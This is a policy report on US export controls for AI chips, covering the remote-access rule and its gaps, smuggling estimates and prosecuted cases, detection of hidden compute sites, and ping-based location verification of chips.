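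The requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, if the seller reports the shipment. This gives American cloud companies an advantage. If Amazon and a Singaporean rival both want to expand in Johor, only the rival has to wait for a licence. But the exclusion covers only the country test, so an American company that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese customer needs a licence like anyone else.

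For physical control, the new records may matter more than the refusals. BIS will receive an application or a report for newly shipped listed chips in these five countries, where before it often received neither. The records won't cover chips that arrived earlier, and in countries such as Japan or the Philippines most shipments will still leave no licence record.

### What could still get past the rule

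A Chinese company can stay below the threshold. If it rents 700 H100s in Japan, the operator knows who the customer is but has no reason to tell BIS. If it rents them in Malaysia, BIS would at least see the operator's licence application, unless the operator is American.

The company can also get 7,000 H100s by renting 700 from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator sees a customer below the limit. The split hardly affects inference, since every site can run its own copy of the model, but training across separate sites is harder. If the customer joins the sites with its own software, BIS could argue that they have become linked, but the operators may not know about one another. Only the customer would know about all ten rentals. An agency could identify them from payments or from the operators' records, which it would first have to request.

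Hidden ownership also defeats the test. A customer may be a Singaporean company with a Singaporean director, owned by a Chinese parent through several shell companies. Under the rule, chip sellers and data centres are supposed to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The operator's compliance staff and the customer's bank are the most likely to notice a problem, but the operator earns rent from the customer and so has little incentive to investigate. BIS can act on suspicion without proving who the owner is. On November 24 the United States blacklisted the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities, citing, according to Mustaffa, a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

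The "knowledge" standard makes these rules harder to enforce. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller can therefore be liable if it refuses to ask questions, but probably not if it asks and is told a convincing lie. Sales chains add to the problem. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to an operator, which rents to a reseller, which serves the Chinese company. The reseller knows the most but may never have handled a chip. The change-of-use provision helps by letting BIS hold the operator responsible for what it learns later.

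The rule still does not cover unlisted graphics cards such as the RTX Pro 5500. An operator that rented a hall full of them to a Chinese company would know it had done so, and Nvidia's sales records might show a large order, but the rule requires neither company to report it.

Data centres in the United States are also outside the rule. American cloud companies can usually see who pays them and could cut off a customer within minutes, so this gap is easier to police than the others. But the export rules do not require them to do so. The bill in Congress could change that, because it would let BIS control the rental itself.

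The exception for recommender systems may be the hardest to check. A social media company can rent thousands of H100s to rank videos, and the same chips can train a language model. The operator might notice the switch from a change in power use or network traffic, but BIS would not see it in its own paperwork.

### Reasons and objections

The government presents the rule as an extension of the owner test. If a Chinese company needs a licence to buy 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let it rent them there without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that this much computing power could train or run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule aims to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China,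 welcomed the rule and said China had exploited such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The argument about consistency is strong, but the argument about danger fits the threshold less well, because 760 H100s can run a capable model around the clock but cannot train a frontier one. A rule aimed only at frontier training could have set the limit much higher. A low limit makes more sense if the government is also worried about inference, or expects Chinese companies to combine many small sites.

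BIS's press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This could matter because companies will ask BIS what terms such as "linked" mean. The government also skipped the usual public comment period before a rule takes effect. It published the text on November 16, put it into force three days later and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

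Companies in the region have mostly complained about uncertainty and cost. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that industry leaders in Malaysia want clearer guidance and help for affected firms. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) reports that Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule is still interim.

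Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects that depend on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding, although investors had not left the market. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity that operators in South-East Asia have signed for "may not happen". This is a guess, but he gave a plausible reason, that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance and set half of it aside for Chinese clients.

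Governments in the region have been cautious. Singapore defended its reputation and said it does not condone companies that use their links with the city to evade other countries' laws. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that the two governments will discuss how to maintain Singapore's "trusted access" to American technology. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared and would look more closely at data centres, and Indonesia was still reviewing the rule, according to Ang. None of these first responses rejected the rule's aim, but the governments were under some pressure because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the rule.

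Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules but said he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing process and the rules on serving third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the Megaspeed blacklisting, his ministry directed that operators not host the seven entities, lease space to them or provide them services. But a few days earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and would need to see shipping records before it could act.

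## How many controlled chips are not where they should be?

Several hundred thousand controlled chips are probably not where they should be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 211,000 and 1.1 million. Many were newer, faster chips, so the total equals about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. Tavenner's figure of "over 450,000" chips, which he gives without naming an author, very likely comes from this estimate.

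The estimate comes from a statistical model. The cases behind it, drawn from indictments and journalists, total only about 157,000 chips. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Where sellers lose sight of a chip

Most AI chips that American companies sell abroad are made outside the United States, so US law enforcement has few chances to intercept them. The chips may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is another opportunity for smuggling, according to Tavenner's interview.

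In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally and then re-exports them. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The shell company often disappears afterwards, which leaves investigators with nobody to question. The Chinese police are unlikely to help much, because reselling these chips is legal in China.

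A server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, and its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). A maker's shipping record gives investigators a place to start, but it doesn't show the rest of the route.

### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro allegedly assembled many of the servers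 in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which had them repackaged and shipped to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

On this account, Super Micro lost control of the servers when it delivered them to Company-1. From then on, it depended on Company-1 and the defendants to tell it where they were. Its compliance staff became suspicious, and they put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre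 space.

The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the company's auditors to count. In December 2025 they allegedly used some of the same replicas, with new labels and serial numbers, to deceive an inspector from the US Commerce Department.

These servers' electricity needs could have raised doubts earlier. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm. He calculates that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW.

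Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men deceived it. Sun's plea makes the basic account more credible, but it doesn't establish the case against the other two or show how many servers reached China. The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of that was diverted.

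### A front company in Florida

In another case, the seller lost control of the chips before they left the United States. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes November 2025 charges against four people for allegedly running a front company in Florida. Chinese firms allegedly wired the company $4 million to buy Nvidia chips and export them illegally. Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Law enforcement stopped two more alleged attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s.

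A sale to a company in Florida needs no export licence, so BIS would have had no application to review. The exporter should have applied for a licence before sending the chips abroad, but a smuggler has no reason to apply.

### Were Megaspeed's chips missing?

Even establishing whether chips have gone missing can be hard. Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia could find only about 86,000.

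Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling and has announced an inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers, the audit will be much more convincing if someone independent chooses the auditor and checks that the servers work.

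The Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find make up about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases. Super Micro accounts for another 141,000, so the two cases make up almost 90% of the total. If all of Megaspeed's chips are in Southeast Asia, the total falls by two-fifths. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

In a much larger allegation, two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed itself bought.

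### What Nvidia has said

In 2024 journalists reported that dozens of dealers in China were selling banned chips, so Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive officer, was wrong to say in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to prosecutors, smugglers had also moved $510 million worth of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips to China in the weeks just before he spoke, though he may not have known about those shipments.

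On December 3, 2026, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) was more careful about Nvidia's own role. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. His statement could be true even if Nvidia missed warning signs. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying and asked why the government had let the sales continue (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony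 Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### How the estimate works

Epoch AI combines two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. One starts with the total from its list of alleged diversions, reduces it to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides by the share of smuggling that Epoch thinks has been discovered. Epoch's central guess for that share is about 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The guess is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier offences too.

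Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions reached China. If investigators and journalists have detected 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they have detected 25%, it is 600,000, and if 10%, it is 1.5 million.

The other method starts with dealers inside China. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of dealers by a range for each dealer's annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips in normal periods, then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a central estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the list of cases. The closeness of the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but their ranges are so wide that they could overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

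CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, gives similar estimates for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended those figures to 2025. The table gives central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Chips in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
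| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

(The central estimates are medians, so the two years do not add up exactly to the total.)

The three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI's calculation of dealers' sales also draws on CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents, at 452,000 for ChinaTalk and 663,000 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because it thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

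### What trade records show

Customs records provide a check that doesn't require guessing a detection rate. Every legal shipment between two countries should be recorded twice, as an export by one and an import by the other. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared the two sets of records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

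Smuggling could explain most of the $3.2 billion gap. A smuggler has reason to mislabel servers when they leave Malaysia but less reason to do so when they arrive in China, since China does not enforce American export rules. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers mislabelled as "computer components" and worth about US$13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October. Together the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap.

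Some of the mismatch between import and export records has innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. China could therefore record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Trade figures for servers also include machines without restricted chips.

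At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Super Micro case including each chip's share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate, a plausible share for one route among several.

### Three routes in public documents

Kondi searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for individual transactions in an investigation for C4ADS. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without the proper credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

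Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The remaining route is hidden ownership. Megaspeed, for example, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and Kondi traces a web of owners behind the company who may have ties to China. That sum covers everything Megaspeed imported, so it doesn't measure how much of the hardware was diverted.

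The first two totals are tiny compared with the Super Micro case, and Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem. The university figures cover only about six months, and she counted chips only where documents named them explicitly. Her findings are better evidence of who buys the chips and how they travel than of the problem's scale.

### What the numbers mean for a search

All these figures depend on what someone happened to notice, and a rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing. The trend in 2026 is also unclear. Epoch AI thinks smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, but since then the authorities have disrupted several large operations and the US government has allowed some legal sales. H200 server prices in mainland China had tripled by October 2026, which could mean that fewer chips are getting through, or just that demand has grown.

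This uncertainty would be a serious problem for an agreement that required countries to register every existing chip. If inspectors found 300,000 smuggled chips in China, they could not tell from these estimates whether they had found nearly all of them or little more than a quarter.

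## How small can a computing site be before it cannot be found?

A computing site with about 10,000 H100s or more is fairly easy to find if nobody is trying to hide it. A smaller site starts to look like any other commercial building, and one with 100 chips has almost nothing unusual visible from outside. These figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 study of how small a site can get before each way of enforcing an AI agreement stops working.

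They divide enforcement into three problems: keeping known chips under control, making sure new chips go straight from the factory into monitored data centres, and finding hidden capacity, meaning existing chips in places the monitors don't know about.

Of the ways to enforce an agreement on AI chips, the search for hidden computing capacity will probably fail first. An agreement would set a threshold, the amount of computing power needed to break its rules. That threshold would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. A lower threshold makes known chips more expensive to control but not much harder, since inspectors monitor each chip individually. Tracking new chips also still works, because the records follow each chip from the factory. But a search depends on the site standing out from its surroundings, and a smaller site resembles more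 ordinary buildings.

The existing proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten set very different thresholds. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban any system faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, the speed of roughly 100,000 H100s, and require a licence above about 1,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would set the ban threshold at roughly 10,000 H100s and the licence threshold at 100. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor groups of chips from 16 H100s upwards.

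Across eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15 kinds of measure for controlling known chips, 11 for tracking new ones and only 8 for finding hidden capacity. Because progress on detection may be harder to achieve, they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it.

### What a site gives away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site must remove. At one kilowatt per chip, 10,000 H100s produce about 10 MW of heat, and they fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre of floor, dozens of times what an office gives off. The usual solution is a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW and look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only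 3% of smaller ones do.

A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers of any kind, but a search would still have to consider more than 100,000 buildings. A container with 100 H100s needs only the kind of packaged air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

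Electricity use is another clue, because a data centre draws a lot of power day and night, while most businesses use much less when they are closed. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals can also produce one. So can cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, averaging 75 MW each. At 1 MW, the candidates also include cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and at 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of similar customers.

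Koopmanschap and Barten report that Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds worldwide drew more than 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 MW. Searching down to 0.1 MW would therefore mean checking roughly 8 to 90 times as many data centres, not counting any other buildings. Pilz and Heim thought their count of large sites was probably too low, because it missed some company-run and Chinese facilities. The count is also out of date, because companies have built many large AI data centres since 2023.

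Paper records are most useful for finding large sites. Data centres usually have diesel generators for power cuts, and American authorities normally require an air-quality permit that lists the number and size of the generators. Big projects also produce news stories, company announcements and suppliers' documents. A small cluster may produce only an invoice, which names the buyer but not necessarily the building.

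Whistleblowers are the most promising source of information about small sites, though researchers disagree about how useful they would be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to become less useful as sites shrink, because fewer people work at each one. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and checks on who has held each chip could both work even if a developer split a project across fairly small clusters. Both views can be right, because a single cluster of 100 chips may need only a few staff, but someone who wanted 10,000 chips in 100 such clusters would need many buyers, installers and engineers, any of whom could talk.

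The table summarises how these signals change with size when nobody is hiding the site.

| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
| Cooling seen from above | Large and distinctive | Unusual for a small building | Similar to a hotel or hospital | Ordinary air conditioning |
| Continuous power use | Obvious to the utility, like heavy industry | Noticeable, but shared with factories and crypto mines | Similar to a cold store | Similar to millions of businesses |
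| Permits and company records | Usually plentiful | Often available | Sparse | Perhaps only an invoice |
| People who could report it | Many | Fewer | Few | A handful |

Not every searcher can use all of these signals. Any government can photograph a site from space without permission. Drones and aircraft show more detail, but they need access to the airspace and still show only the outside of the building. Electricity records require the utility's cooperation. American authorities could therefore use much better tools to search for a 1 MW site in Ohio than for one in Inner Mongolia.

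### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

The main evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. At least one of those four was a small university cluster.

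This leaves no evidence between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range, which is equivalent to roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. Four sites is also a small sample. A program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. False alarms matter a great deal in a real search. If an agency scans a million buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors will have 10,000 false alarms to check, perhaps to find a single hidden site.

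Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s relies on this one analysis, which shows that a site of that size can be detected but leaves open whether smaller ones can. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

The limit also changes as chips improve, because cameras and electricity meters detect power use, not computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with 16 MW of computing equipment and the capacity of 20,000 H100s, so 10 MW of the same equipment would match about 12,500. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, 10 MW will support the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s in three years. A site just below the visible size could then hold almost three times as much capacity as it could today.

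### What Epoch AI has found with public sources

The best public evidence about large sites is a catalogue that Epoch AI launched in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). It now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

Researchers usually start with a lead from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue gives an example from Mississippi. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, the researchers searched satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

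Analysts recognise a data centre by its combination of cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. To estimate its power, they count the cooling units, measure the fans and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

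Epoch AI expects its estimate for a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. The estimate can be far off if researchers misidentify equipment. They once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI judges that one building at a CoreWeave data centre in Virginia is in use because the moving fans leave coloured streaks in the image. The data centre has a capacity of about 88,000 H100-equivalents.

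On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten, using earlier data, put it at 15%. A site may therefore be missing from the catalogue because researchers have not reached it yet, rather than because it is hard to find. They prioritize the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024.

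Some gaps will be harder to close. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of capacity, and that some large sites lack obvious cooling equipment. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Public records are also much thinner in some countries. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that in early 2025 an older list of AI clusters included only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

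The catalogue shows that a small team can find very large sites once it has a lead. It is weaker evidence about sites that nobody has mentioned in public, because most of the companies it covers were not hiding their data centres, and many wanted customers and investors to know about them.

### How much capacity could be hidden?

The number of chips produced limits how many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start with about 20.2 million chips produced by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI figures that are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

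Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of this remainder, which would leave about 1 million unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would contain all of them, if one operator had somehow collected them in one place.

Many of the smaller owners operate openly. Epoch AI's ownership *Methodology* says that cloud companies outside the big five may own most of the remaining Nvidia capacity. Other owners include national AI projects and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. An authority could ask these owners where their chips are.

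Smuggled chips are more worrying because whoever holds them has little reason to declare them. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would fit within Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 million, but the top of its range, 1.6 million, would not. A cautious inspector should therefore allow for at least 1.6 million hidden H100-equivalents, plus any that other owners fail to declare. The largest single cluster is probably much smaller, because dozens of dealers sold smuggled chips, often a few hundred at a time.

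The figure of one million, about 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, also needs updating for the chips made in 2026. If the stock reaches 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and the untraceable share stays the same, about 3 million will be unaccounted for. For comparison, a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a competent Chinese effort could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI capacity before a deal without leaving the United States clear evidence. With a stock of 60 million, that would be 60,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents.

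All of these calculations subtract one large, uncertain number from another, so small errors matter. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) corrected an error in counting Oracle's chips that had inflated the "other" group by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for in total. Epoch AI bases its totals mainly on company revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two. Factory production records would give a much more certain total, but inspectors would need access to them.

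Epoch AI can name the owners of nearly 80% of the world's computing capacity, but its catalogue gives locations for less than half. Under an agreement, the owners would have to declare the remaining locations, and inspectors would have to check that the declarations were complete.

### When someone is trying to hide a site

The evidence so far comes mostly from ordinary sites, and a government or company trying to hide one could weaken some of the signals. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They stress that their estimate of how well concealment could work is very uncertain.

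Combining detection methods helps, but less for a hidden site than for an ordinary one. Suppose that satellite images miss 30% of sites of a certain size and electricity records miss 40%. If the two methods fail independently, both will miss only 12% of sites. But an operator who is hiding a site will try to defeat both methods, so a site that escapes one is more likely to escape the other. The share that both miss could therefore be as high as 30%, or higher if concealment also makes each method less reliable.

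Heat and vibration sensors have similar limits. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because AI chips give off so much heat. But small sites produce no more heat than many ordinary businesses. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors can help with underground sites, where cameras are of little use, but they have to be close to the building. Inspectors can therefore use them to help confirm a suspicion, but not to search a whole country.

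Investigators would still need a way to check a suspicious building, and Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images with inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing an agreement properly at home. Each could search its own territory using electricity records, permits and police powers, but in the other's territory it would have to rely on satellites, informants and whatever access the other government allowed.

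## Can a chip's location be checked from afar?

A chip's location can be checked roughly from afar if the chip is switched on, connected to the internet and able to prove its identity. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which gives the maximum distance between them. That maximum is often tens or hundreds of kilometres, so the method can show that a chip is not in China but can rarely show which building it is in. Because the chip has to reply, the method can confirm where declared chips are but cannot find hidden ones.

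Brass and Aarne studied the method for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Their report, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), concluded that timing was the most promising way to check a chip's location and that chip makers could probably add it through software alone.

### How a timed reply limits the distance

The trusted computer is called a landmark server, and the method is called ping-based location verification, after the "ping" messages that engineers use to measure network delays. A check has four steps.

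1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server uses the chip's certificate to confirm that the signature came from that chip.
4. The server converts the time between sending and receiving into a maximum distance.

The manufacturer stores the key in the chip and issues the certificate, which lets others check signatures without learning the key. This kind of proof is called an attestation, and it can also show which software the chip is running. The random number must be new each time. Otherwise, an owner could record the chip's answer, ship the chip elsewhere and replay the recording.

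The formula for the distance is:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. In optical fibre, the signal covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). Processing time is how long the chip takes to sign the number. If this time isn't known exactly, the server should subtract the shortest time the chip could need, or nothing, because subtracting too much would make the chip look closer than it is.

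Most AI chips cannot run this exchange themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages on. A later technical proposal with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends that several landmark servers each measure the delay repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the shortest result. Network traffic can only add delay, so the shortest time gives the tightest limit on how far the chip can be from each server.

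### Johor and Hanoi

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, across the water from Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore measures a round trip of 5 ms to the chip. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per ms, so if the processing time is negligible, the chip is within 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km of the server. But part of the route could be a radio or laser link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, so the safest limit is 750 km.

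Either limit rules out mainland China. Even the island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 ms. But the check doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor, because a 500 km circle around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. More landmark servers would narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

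Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi is much harder, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. A landmark server in Singapore cannot rule out China, because Hainan is closer to Singapore than Hanoi is, so any circle around Singapore that includes Hanoi also includes part of China. A landmark server in Hanoi could rule it out, but only if the reply arrived within 1.4 ms, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or 0.9 ms, assuming they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A good connection is fast enough, but a small detour in the network would make a chip that really is in Hanoi fail the check.

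The IAPS study therefore suggests only a few landmark servers in each region far from restricted countries, such as North America and Western Europe, but about one per major city or subregion in places like East Asia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that other network evidence could support the timing measurements when a site is close to a border. For example, the route that messages take might show whether they crossed the border.

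### Can an owner fake the distance?

An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply is weak evidence of location, because it could come from a chip in China or from one in Johor with a bad connection. The IAPS study recommends a fixed time limit, so that a chip that replies too slowly is not verified as being outside a restricted country.

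Delaying replies helps a cheating owner more if the system estimates the chip's exact position, because the owner can shift the estimate by slowing replies to some landmark servers more than others. The IAPS study cites research in which attackers moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of avoiding detection. A system that only checks whether the chip is within a certain distance avoids this problem.

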